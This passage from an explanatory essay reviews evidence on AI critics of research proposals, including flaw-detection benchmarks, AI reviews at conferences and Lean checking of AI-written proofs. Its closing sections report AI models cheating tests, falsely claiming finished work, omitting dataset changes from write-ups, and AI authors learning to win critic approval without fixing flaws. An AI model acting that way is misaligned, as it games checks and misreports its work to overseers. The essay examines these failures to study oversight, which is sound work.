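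A reviewer of a real proposal doesn't know what type of flaw to look for. An AI critic could search for each of the eight types in turn, much as the software inspectors with scenarios each looked for one class of fault. If the plan had only one flaw, seven of the eight searches would be for flaws it doesn't have. We can't estimate from this experiment how many false alarms those searches would raise, because every pair contained a flaw.

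Models also scored higher when they were allowed to reason for longer, with diminishing returns. Longer reasoning usually did not make up for using a weaker model, since Opus 5 on its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most of the other models on their highest.

### How reliable is the answer key?

People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, mostly ones that were hard for models, and judged 166 to have a real and consequential flaw. After adjusting for the oversampling of hard pairs, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 91%. In most of the rejected pairs, the edit changed the method, but the checker wasn't convinced that it made the experiment clearly worse.

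A perfect judge that agreed with the key on every valid pair and on half of the rest would score about 93%, so that is a fairer standard than 100% for Opus 5's score of 77.9%. Invalid pairs are most common among those that all three strong models failed. Checkers accepted only 66% of these, so about a third of the apparent failures may be due to errors in the key.

The 86% could also be too high. Only one person checked each pair. In 73 pairs, the checker at first preferred the flawed plan, but in 46 of these accepted the flaw as valid after reading the explanation. Some of these checkers had presumably missed the flaw, but a confident explanation can also persuade someone that a harmless choice is a flaw.

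Before seeing the explanation, checkers picked the original in 59% of pairs. This figure isn't comparable to the models' scores, because the sample had too many hard pairs and checkers could answer "unclear". Unlike the models, checkers also knew about the tampering and saw the differences highlighted. Nobody has measured how well people do on this benchmark without that help.

### Scoring one plan at a time

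A reviewer rarely has a sound copy of the same proposal to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues therefore also took a sample of 1,000 pairs and had models score each plan alone, three times, from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as correct if the original had the higher average score.

Opus 5 was again the best when scoring plans alone, with 68.8%. Chance is 50% here, so this figure should be compared with its accuracy in a single presentation of a pair, which was above 85%, not with its 77.9%. Every model did worse when scoring plans alone, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Results from the two methods correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.26) on which pairs a model could solve.

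Even 68.8% may overstate how well the model screens proposals. Scoring the original proposal 82 and the flawed one 80 counts as a success. But the instructions define any score from 70 to 89 as "sound", so a laboratory that ran every proposal rated sound would run both.

Scoring plans separately removes the effect of order. It may also reduce the influence of superficial traits such as length and tone, because side-by-side comparison makes both people and models more sensitive to them, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). But models that score one answer at a time are easier to fool with answers written to exploit them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses the term "distracted evaluation" for cases where an irrelevant feature changes a model's judgement in either format.

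### Deciding whether a proposal is good enough

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this decision on real research plans, most of which had no planted flaws. The researchers started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, one of the conferences used for Tampered ML. A model extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from selected papers and left out the results. A proposal counted as strong if reviewers had given the paper an average soundness score of at least 3, and as weak if the average was 2 or less. The researchers excluded papers with scores in between and those whose reviewers disagreed widely, which left 641 strong proposals and 458 weak ones.

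Twelve models then rated each proposal as high or low. On average, they approved 91.8% of the strong proposals, but also 74.0% of the weak ones. Ho and colleagues call this an optimism bias. They then told the models to answer "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear and compelling. Approvals fell to 19.9% for weak proposals, but also to 36.2% for strong ones.

| Model | Standard: weak approved | Standard: strong approved | Gap (points) | Strict: weak approved | Strict: strong approved | Gap (points) |
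|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 39.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 32.0 | 5.6% | 18.8% | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 25.4 | 27.8% | 66.4% | 38.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 22.1 | 10.9% | 35.9% | 25.0 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 1.4 | 60.7% | 76.1% | 15.4 |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 17.8 | 19.9% | 36.2% | 16.3 |

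Suppose a model scores every proposal and approves those above some threshold. If the threshold rises, the model rejects more proposals, both weak and strong, but its scores are no more accurate. A model that had become better at telling the two apart would reject more of the weak proposals and still approve most of the strong ones. The strict prompt hardly changed the average gap between the approval rates for strong and weak proposals, so it seems mainly to have raised the threshold.

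The effect varied a lot between models. GPT-5.4 had the widest gap with the standard prompt but rejected everything with the strict one. The stricter threshold was more useful for Opus 4.6, which had been approving nearly everything. This doesn't necessarily mean its judgement improved, because a threshold low enough to pass almost every proposal can hide an ability to rank them.

Suppose a research team has 100 proposals, of which 80 are weak. With the standard prompt, the average model would approve about 59 weak proposals and 18 strong ones. With the strict prompt, it would approve about 16 weak and 7 strong. The team would run far fewer weak experiments, but it would also miss 11 strong ones, and 69% of the experiments it ran would still be weak, compared with 76% under the standard prompt. Whether the strict prompt is worth using depends on how much an experiment costs and how much the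 team would gain from a strong one.

A strict critic can also look better than it is if it sees only bad work, as in the *BMJ* trial. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI reviewers rejected both papers that AI agents had written, but both deserved rejection, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the reviewers were discerning or just strict.

### Attempts to explain the approvals

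Ho and colleagues found that a Qwen model rejected 19% of the weak proposals both before and after it was trained to follow instructions, so training chatbots to be agreeable may not be why it rejected so few. Larger size didn't help either, as the smallest Qwen model rejected 31% and one many times larger rejected 19%.

The models might also have lacked knowledge of earlier research. Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval, a system that searches for related papers before scoring a proposal. At its strictest cut-off, it approved 66% of weak proposals and 73% of strong ones, a gap of about 8 points. This result is more balanced than either prompt's, as Ho and colleagues say, but the strict prompt had a gap of 16 points on the same 396 proposals, so there is no sign that the search helped the system tell weak proposals from strong ones.

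Approving every proposal above a certain length, regardless of content, would work about as well as the average model. This rule would let through 42% of the weak proposals and 63% of the strong ones, a gap of 22 points. Ho and colleagues used the known labels to set the cut-off, which gave the rule an advantage. The rule may work only because careful researchers describe more experiments.

### Were the models wrong, or the labels?

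The conference's reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have marked some down for disappointing results or other problems that the plan didn't reveal. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher judging each proposal. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers called unsound, and 65.3% of those in the same set that were unsound according to the conference's labels. So the high approval rate doesn't depend on the reviewers having seen the results.

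The published percentages also imply that the experts approved 17 of the 208 proposals with weak labels (8%) and 69 of the 119 with strong ones (58%), a gap of 50 points. On this set, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt, had a gap of about 38 points, and the average was 18. Ho and colleagues don't make this comparison.

This is some of the only evidence comparing how people and models judge the same research plans. It suggests that people judge them better, but it has several weaknesses. The experts and the conference's reviewers come from the same field and may share tastes that have little to do with soundness. Each proposal had only one expert, so we can't measure how much experts would have disagreed with each other. The models are also out of date. Opus 5 scored far higher on Tampered ML than Opus 4.6, which was one of the better models here.

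The experts rejected 42% of the proposals labelled strong. They may have been too strict, or the plans may have lacked details in the full papers that convinced those papers' reviewers. Ho and colleagues warn that these judgements don't establish the best that people could do.

The plans did affect the models' verdicts. Ho and colleagues took 100 strong proposals and replaced the datasets and measurements with ones from an unrelated field, so the experiments no longer had anything to do with the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

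The models were less reliable with subtler problems. One weak proposal was for a speech-processing system that would train on both sound and video but need only one of them when used. This was claimed to save computing power, but the proposal didn't list any measure of it. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission and called it important, but approved the proposal anyway. As in Tampered ML, spotting a problem was not enough to change the verdict. Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might already cover the measurement implicitly.

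### Why the two benchmarks can disagree

Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the three strongest models that Ebadian and colleagues used to sort their pairs by difficulty, yet it approved 74% of the weak proposals in *SoundnessBench*. Both results are possible because choosing between two plans doesn't require a threshold for approval, so a model that would approve both can still pick the better one. The plans in a pair are also worded almost identically, with only about 21 words different, so the model can tell where to look. A model judging a single proposal has to find the weaknesses itself and then decide whether they justify rejection.

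The labels also mean different things. In Tampered ML, the original only has to be sounder than its altered copy, so both plans could be poor. In SoundnessBench, a low score from reviewers may reflect several small problems or a general lack of confidence in the work. The standard prompt also describes low-rated proposals as a "weak scientific contribution", which could include a valid experiment on a trivial question.

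The first kind of test is therefore more relevant to a research team that uses a critic to choose among drafts of one experiment, and the second is more relevant if the team uses the critic to decide which experiments to run.

### Grant proposals and laboratory protocols

Both benchmarks cover only machine learning. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) took six real applications to the UK's funder of engineering and physical sciences. They made 42 kinds of damaging change to them, such as inflating a budget, removing key staff or making the methods vague, and had a small open-weight model review the altered versions. The reviews caught 21.2% of the planted weaknesses.

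The model caught 6% of clarity problems, its lowest rate for any type of flaw. It seems to have worked out undefined abbreviations from context instead of objecting to them. Its highest rate was 41%, for proposals that no longer fitted the aims of the funding call, though the researchers had created that mismatch by altering the call instead of the proposal.

The model's detection rate was 29% when it reviewed the proposal in sections and 17% when it read everything at once. A "council" of five simulated reviewers with different priorities also scored 17%. Its chair gave less weight to unusual comments, so it may have dropped flaws that only one member noticed. These results come from one small model, and few of the changes made to the proposals were flaws in experimental design, so they are weak evidence of how the best models would handle a confound in a grant application.

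*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 2,267 UK applications without planted flaws. Every model gave higher average scores than the human reviewers in all four funding rounds. A funder could correct for that by subtracting a constant, but this wouldn't improve the ranking of applications. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer's, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. The models saw only two sections of each application, so they might do better if they saw the rest.

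*LabCompiler* (2026) extends this kind of test to laboratory protocols. Some of the errors are planted, such as an incubation temperature changed from 37°C to 4°C, and others are real mistakes by student teams in a biology competition. The system has to repair the faulty step without changing the correct ones.

Another approach is to make the proposal easier to judge. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, require every proposal to state in advance what result would prove it wrong. The psychologists in the nap study would have to name a result that counts against a benefit from napping, and a reviewer could then ask whether a study of 60 students could produce it. Wang and colleagues used this format to compare how well four models write proposals. That comparison doesn't test whether the format helps a critic catch flaws.

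Researchers can avoid arguments about labels by running the experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) does this for 288 ideas and compares the results with five recent models' predictions. But this tests whether a model can tell which ideas will work, which is different from finding flaws in a proposal, because a sound experiment may show that an idea doesn't work.

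## AI reviewers working alongside people

An AI critic's objections usually go to a person who decides which ones to act on. That person may dismiss a correct objection, accept a false one, or read less carefully because the critic has already checked the document. The critic's detection rate alone therefore doesn't show how well the two work together. A proper test would have people review documents with known flaws, with and without a critic's help, and count the flaws they report.

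### Two early experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI ran early experiments of this kind on short summaries rather than research papers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to point out flaws in summaries, then showed the critiques to people who were judging the summaries. People found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. The critiques also helped them find flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

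In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and the researchers used these examples to train a critic called CriticGPT. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

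So the people in the second experiment helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. That is easier with code or summaries than with research. A programmer can run the code to see whether a bug is real, and a reader can compare a summary with the original text. If a critic objects that the two rooms in the nap study could affect memory, the reviewer has to decide whether that is plausible, with nothing in the proposal to check it against.

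### An AI review for every paper at a conference

The largest live use of AI reviews took place at AAAI, a major conference on AI research. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 meeting got one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews were clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and didn't replace any human reviewer.

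The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code when checking the evaluations and the mathematics, and search the web when judging significance. It then drafted a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar per paper.

The organisers surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, each about one human or AI review. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22).

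| Statement about the AI review | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was useful | Everyone | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| It found concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | Committee | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught | Committee | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | Committee | 13.8% | 55.6% |
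| It raised important points that the human reviews omitted | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

These are opinions from a small and self-selected group. Only 2,009 of the responses concerned AI reviews, or about one for every eleven papers. Different groups also dominated the ratings, with authors giving 65% of those for human reviews and committee members giving 71% of those for AI reviews. Authors may resent a human reviewer who wanted to reject their paper, whereas the AI reviews made no recommendations. Authors did prefer AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

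Biswas and colleagues measured error detection separately by having a model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference, one per altered copy. The full system caught 500 (63.9%), compared with 336 (42.9%) for a single prompt asking for a review. The full system did best on correctness (76.4%) and worst on significance (44.8%). This fits the most common complaint in the survey's written comments, that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly.

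The system also dropped some correct objections when it condensed its findings into one review. The stage devoted to significance caught 82 of the 154 errors of that type, but the final reviews mentioned only 69, so at least 13 were left out.

No human reviewers read the altered papers, so the 63.9% is the system's result alone. In its comparison of benchmarks, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports that the test didn't cover false alarms on unaltered papers either.

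The benefit of such a system to a conference depends on whether reviewers accept its correct objections. Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of the flaws unaided and the AI system independently catches 64%. Together they find 75%. But if the reviewer accepts only half of the system's correct objections about flaws they missed, the final verdict reflects only 52% of the flaws, less than the system catches alone. The reviewer would have to accept about three quarters of those objections to match the system. Human and AI reviewers probably tend to catch the same easy flaws, which would reduce the gain from combining them.

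The survey gives some reason to worry about this, since only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. That doesn't necessarily mean they ignored good objections, because many AI reviews may have confirmed what the reviewer already thought or raised points too small to affect the decision. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show which decisions would have been different without one.

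### Feedback on the reviews themselves

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the 2025 ICLR conference that did have a comparison group. The trial tested a different kind of help, an LLM system that commented on human reviews. The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for comments.

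About an hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, the system could post suggestions that only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see. The system prompted the reviewer to add detail where a criticism was vague, pointed to passages that might answer a question, and flagged unprofessional remarks. By design, it did not suggest new criticisms of the paper.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. This slightly overstates the effect, because another 3,521 eligible reviews received no suggestions, mostly because the system judged that they didn't need any. Counting all the eligible reviews, reviewers revised at least 22.4%. (The article says that less than 8% of the selected reviews got no feedback. The correct figure is 15.7%; the lower one is their share of all reviews, including the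 control group's.)

Reviews eligible for feedback grew by an average of 21 words, compared with 7 in the control group. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review to the original in 89 of 100 cases. Thakkar and colleagues chose these cases from reviews where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% doesn't apply to revised reviews in general. Authors' replies were 6% longer when their reviewer had been eligible for feedback. Papers with at least one eligible review had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

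None of these results measures how many flaws reviewers found. The suggestions could still help a reviewer explain a half-noticed flaw more usefully to authors, but they wouldn't help a reviewer who hadn't noticed any problem. If a reviewer of the nap proposal wrote that "the control condition seems weak", the system would ask what was weak about it, and the reviewer might then mention the two rooms.

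The system could also help reviewers correct misunderstandings of a paper. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After feedback from the system that the paper already seemed to report results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Such corrections were rare because the researchers allowed the system to flag a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage.

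### AI reviews against well-paid human ones

Conference reviewers are busy and unpaid, so it may not mean much if an AI outperforms them. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, made a tougher comparison, using reviews from a service at Harvard that pays experts well to review academics' drafts before submission and asks them to be comprehensive. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

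The researchers collected 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. In one condition, it received the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In another, it had specially written instructions and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample.

The AI reviews did better on every measure. They cited no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviewers'. The lower error rate conflicts with the AAAI survey, where respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors. The AAAI reviews came from a model available in 2025, which may explain part of the difference. King and Worthington also checked claims against the manuscripts instead of asking readers for their impressions.

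The study doesn't give a detection rate because there was no list of known flaws in these papers. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews. They cite another 2026 comparison, in which human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

### What journals do

Economics journals have gone further than most. In August 2026 the American Economic Association announced that its journals would use Refine, the commercial service from Litvak's benchmark. According to Rousseau's *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* (2026), the journals will run it on papers for which editors have invited a revision or are seriously considering doing so. They will use it only as a technical check, not to judge a paper's importance or to screen submissions in bulk. In an announcement quoted in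 Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026), Refine says the Econometric Society also uses the tool.

This arrangement avoids some known weaknesses of AI critics. The tool doesn't have to judge significance, which the AAAI system did badly, and the journals don't pay to check papers they will reject anyway.

The association reports that authors in a pilot overwhelmingly favoured the tool, but its announcement doesn't give a detection rate or a count of false alarms. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, Refine was among the best systems on methodological design, statistics and internal consistency, but among the weakest on causal inference. That weakness could be serious in economics, where many papers try to establish what causes what. But the test was small, and the tool may have improved since June.

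The journals send the AI's comments to authors and encourage them to address only the ones they find useful. Authors know their papers well and can quickly dismiss false alarms. But they also want to publish, so they have a reason to dismiss an objection that threatens the main result. An editor or another reviewer would be a safer judge of such objections.

Many reviewers also use AI on their own initiative. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of ICLR's reviewers in 2024 used language models to help draft reviews. Biswas and colleagues cite a *Nature* article reporting that more than half of researchers were using AI for peer review by 2026, often against guidance. Some publishers have rules for this, such as the *Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Refereeing* for AAS's astronomy journals. The NIH, a research funder, barred its reviewers in June 2023 from using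 generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques, because that would breach confidentiality.

Unofficial use makes comparisons such as the AAAI survey harder to interpret, because some of the "human" reviews probably had an AI model's help.

### Checking 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians before posting the manuscripts in a public repository with a procedure for revisions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

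Reviewing this much work in the usual way would take almost 5,800 hours, assuming two reviews of each manuscript and the four-hour median from LeBlanc and colleagues' survey of reviewers. Checking a difficult proof can take far longer than four hours.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and broke a construction that the other two relied on. The withdrawn share, 0.4%, isn't an error rate, because nobody could have checked all the manuscripts in a day.

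About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs (Taylor, *Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026). A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved.

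A proof might replace −(x − 2) with −x − 2, when the correct expression is −x + 2. A reviewer might miss the mistake, especially on page 80 of a well-written paper. Lean would reject the step however convincing the surrounding text was.

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. By itself, this is weak evidence that the code prevents errors, because all three failed because of one mistake and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. The way Lean checks a proof is the better reason to trust it.

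### What a proof checker settles

Even if Lean accepts a proof, the code may not prove what the paper says it does. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quotes a passage from the Xena post on this problem. Of 290 theorems in the OpenAI release with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise, and the corollary is itself impressive.

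Lean also lets an author assume a statement without proving it, so a reader has to check what the code assumes. Lean itself has had a bug that meant it could accept invalid proofs. Xena concludes that Lean code is important evidence, but that readers should run some tests first if an AI model wrote it. As of mid-November, nobody had run these tests systematically on the OpenAI release.

These checks are still far less work than reading the whole proof. A reviewer can compare a one-page statement with the paper's theorem and leave several hundred pages of argument to Lean. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about what AI can do here, but they warn that rushing to formalize all of mathematics would probably do lasting damage.

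An experiment plan has no equivalent check, because whether it is sound depends on facts about the world. Suppose that in the nap study, napping adds *a* words to the average score and the quiet room adds *b* words.

Expected difference between the groups = *a* + *b*

Lean could verify that this difference equals the effect of the nap if *b* is zero, but not that *b* is zero, because that depends on how noise affects students' memory.

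A program can check parts of a plan. It can flag that two groups of 35 don't add up to 60, or calculate how likely a study of that size is to detect a given effect. In machine learning, researchers can also run the code on a small scale before paying for the full experiment. But someone has to think of the rooms as a possible cause before a program can calculate their effect.

The same difference applies to omissions. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step unless the author openly marks the gap or assumes the result, but a proposal with no clear exclusion rule still looks complete.

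## Whether the human record carries over to AI critics

No tool checks experiment plans the way Lean checks mathematical proofs, so a person or an AI model has to judge them. AI safety researchers have argued for years about how well such judging can work, and some cite peer review as evidence.

### Is research easier to check than to produce?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, defended a plan for AI systems to produce most alignment research and for people to evaluate it. The plan saves effort only if evaluating research is easier than producing it. Leike argues that evaluation is easier than production in most areas of life. For example, he notes that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build.

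For research, Leike's evidence is the NeurIPS experiment. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours. Yet two committees made the same accept-or-reject decision on 77% of the papers.

That is only slightly better than chance. Each committee rejected most papers, and two committees rejecting that many at random would have agreed on about 65%. Leike also cites 94% agreement on papers rated highly enough for an oral or spotlight presentation. If that figure counts all the papers that neither committee picked, it may mean very little, because two committees that each picked 3% of papers at random would agree on 94% of all papers.

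Agreement between committees is also an indirect test, since two committees can miss the same flaw. Planted-error experiments are more direct, and reviewers in them typically found a quarter to a third of the major errors. This is compatible with Leike's claim, since finding 30% of the major errors in a few hours is a lot for the effort when the study took months. But that detection rate isn't enough for someone who needs to know that a safety study has no fatal flaw.

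Leike accepts that evaluation may be much harder when the author is trying to deceive the evaluator, or when the evaluator can't test the work, as with code that is too risky to run. Reviewers of a research proposal can't test the work either, because the experiment hasn't been run yet.

Alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that checking work is generally easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth attributes the opposite view to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and notes that if Christiano is right, people can delegate most kinds of work. Wentworth's counterexamples are household goods. A shopper can check a chair's price and colour but may not notice its poor ergonomics, so the manufacturer has little reason to improve them. On this view, people who delegate research to AI will get work that is good in the ways they can check, which won't include everything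 that matters.

Leike's partial answer is that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm once an AI critic points it out. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* extends the claim about evaluation to academic research, including alignment research. Tampered ML provides some support. In most cases where its human checkers had at first preferred the flawed plan, they accepted that the flaw was real after reading an explanation. But easy confirmation helps only with flaws that a critic mentions, and a persuasive explanation can be wrong.

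Experiments on reviewers can test whether people notice a flaw and whether they recognise it when someone describes it. They can't test Wentworth's premise that some important flaws are beyond anyone's ability to check, because an experimenter can only plant a flaw that somebody already knows how to recognise.

Carlsmith thinks the answer depends on the type of research. Biologists and physicists can run another experiment or check the mathematics, and Carlsmith thinks they have a fairly strong record of telling good work from bad. Philosophers and futurists mostly have to rely on thinking, and they reach agreement far less often. Much alignment research is experimental, so Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating that part and using it to improve how the rest is evaluated. The AI systems would only need to match top human experts, which makes their work easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

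Peer review is a weak test of this view. Biology corrects many of its mistakes through years of further experiments, while reviewers' detection rates measure only what they catch in a few hours before publication. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this slower correction. Physicists believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds, and the mistake did little harm. But if researchers wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe, they may find out only after deploying it. Review would then have to catch errors that other fields can leave to later research.

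### Time, cost and access to records

Most of the practical differences between people and AI critics favour the AI. Reviewers for the *BMJ* spent less than two hours on each paper, and some probably stopped once they had enough reasons to reject it. A model doesn't get tired, and its user can tell it to keep going. So AI critics will probably catch more of the flaws that people miss through haste than human detection rates suggest. There is less reason to expect them to do better on flaws that people miss because they never ask the right question.

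Having an AI read a paper again is also cheap. GPT-5.5, the best system in Litvak's benchmark, cost about 30 cents per paper, or about $300 for 1,000 papers. A person taking four hours on each would need 4,000 hours. But the models in the benchmark found nothing new when they reread the same papers, so the money is better spent on asking different questions or using different models.

AI critics can also read much more than the paper. An AI system that does research can keep a log of every step, which few human authors do and few reviewers would have time to read. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that run machine-learning studies and write them up. In some runs, the systems used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and their write-ups didn't mention it. The researchers had a language model judge whether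 such studies contained methodological problems, such as reporting only the results that looked best on the test data. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code.

Access to an experiment's log should let AI critics catch many more flaws than people do from a manuscript, but mainly in finished studies, because a proposal has no log yet.

Journals assume that authors have checked their own work. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that this assumption fails when AI agents produce more than their users can read. Within weeks, their groups of agents produced notes, drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science that they estimate would take months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Still, an AI critic with the same detection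 rate as a human reviewer will let more flaws through if nobody has removed the obvious mistakes first.

### Many copies, one blind spot

A human reviewer who always forgets to ask about confounds affects only the papers that person reads, but a model with the same weakness affects every study if a developer uses it to check everything. Adding a second critic helps only if it catches some of what the first one misses.

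Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. For two critics with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, it is:

Both miss = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) × √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and only the first term is left. If two equally good critics always miss the same flaws, *ρ* is 1 and the second one adds nothing.

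Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72. In one analysis, they read the models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, that share rose slightly. The first term of the formula accounts for this, because two inaccurate models will often be wrong together by chance, even if they have little in common.

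Better models may not make AI critics' errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran a test closer to peer review, with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.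 Song also couldn't verify some records for the same-model reviews.

Human reviewers also miss many of the same flaws, but their written criticisms overlap very little. A panel of AI critics will therefore probably gain less from each extra member than a human panel would, especially if the critics are copies of one model.

### Models judging their own kind

Models may also be too generous to work like their own. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which AI judges preferred their own output. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that AI judges did so even when the human work was better. People have a similar bias. Mahoney's behaviourist reviewers were much kinder to a paper whose results suited their views. But a developer that uses only its own models can't choose a reviewer from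 a rival school, as an editor can.

A model that prefers its own work may still be able to find errors in it. In Song's experiment, the model that had written the material did not do significantly worse than GPT-5.4 when it reviewed that material in a new session. But the errors were planted, so the test doesn't show whether a model notices the mistakes it tends to make. If a model writes a confounded plan because it doesn't see the confound, a second copy probably won't see it either. Detection rates for planted errors are therefore likely to overestimate how often a model catches flaws in its own plans.

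### Authors that learn what the critic accepts

A scientist gets a few reviews a year and slowly learns what reviewers like, whereas a developer can train an AI author on a critic's verdicts thousands of times. The training rewards any change that gets more plans approved, whether it removes a flaw or only makes the critic less likely to object. Flaws the critic catches should become rarer, but those it misses may not.

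Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to have the same effect, and they cite worrying behaviour in current models. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. They also expect AI authors to make mistakes that people wouldn't. For instance, an agent might name a file in a way that reveals a test's purpose to the model being tested. Experiments with human mistakes can't show how often reviewers would notice such mistakes.

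This is probably the strongest reason to expect AI critics to do worse in practice than in tests. Ebadian and colleagues call their accuracy figures optimistic for real oversight, because a real plan may have several interacting weaknesses and no sound version to compare it with. Also, no author in their benchmark had trained against the critics. A developer could keep some critics out of training and use them only to check the results, which would give some warning if the main critic's detection rate had fallen.

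### Authors who hide flaws on purpose

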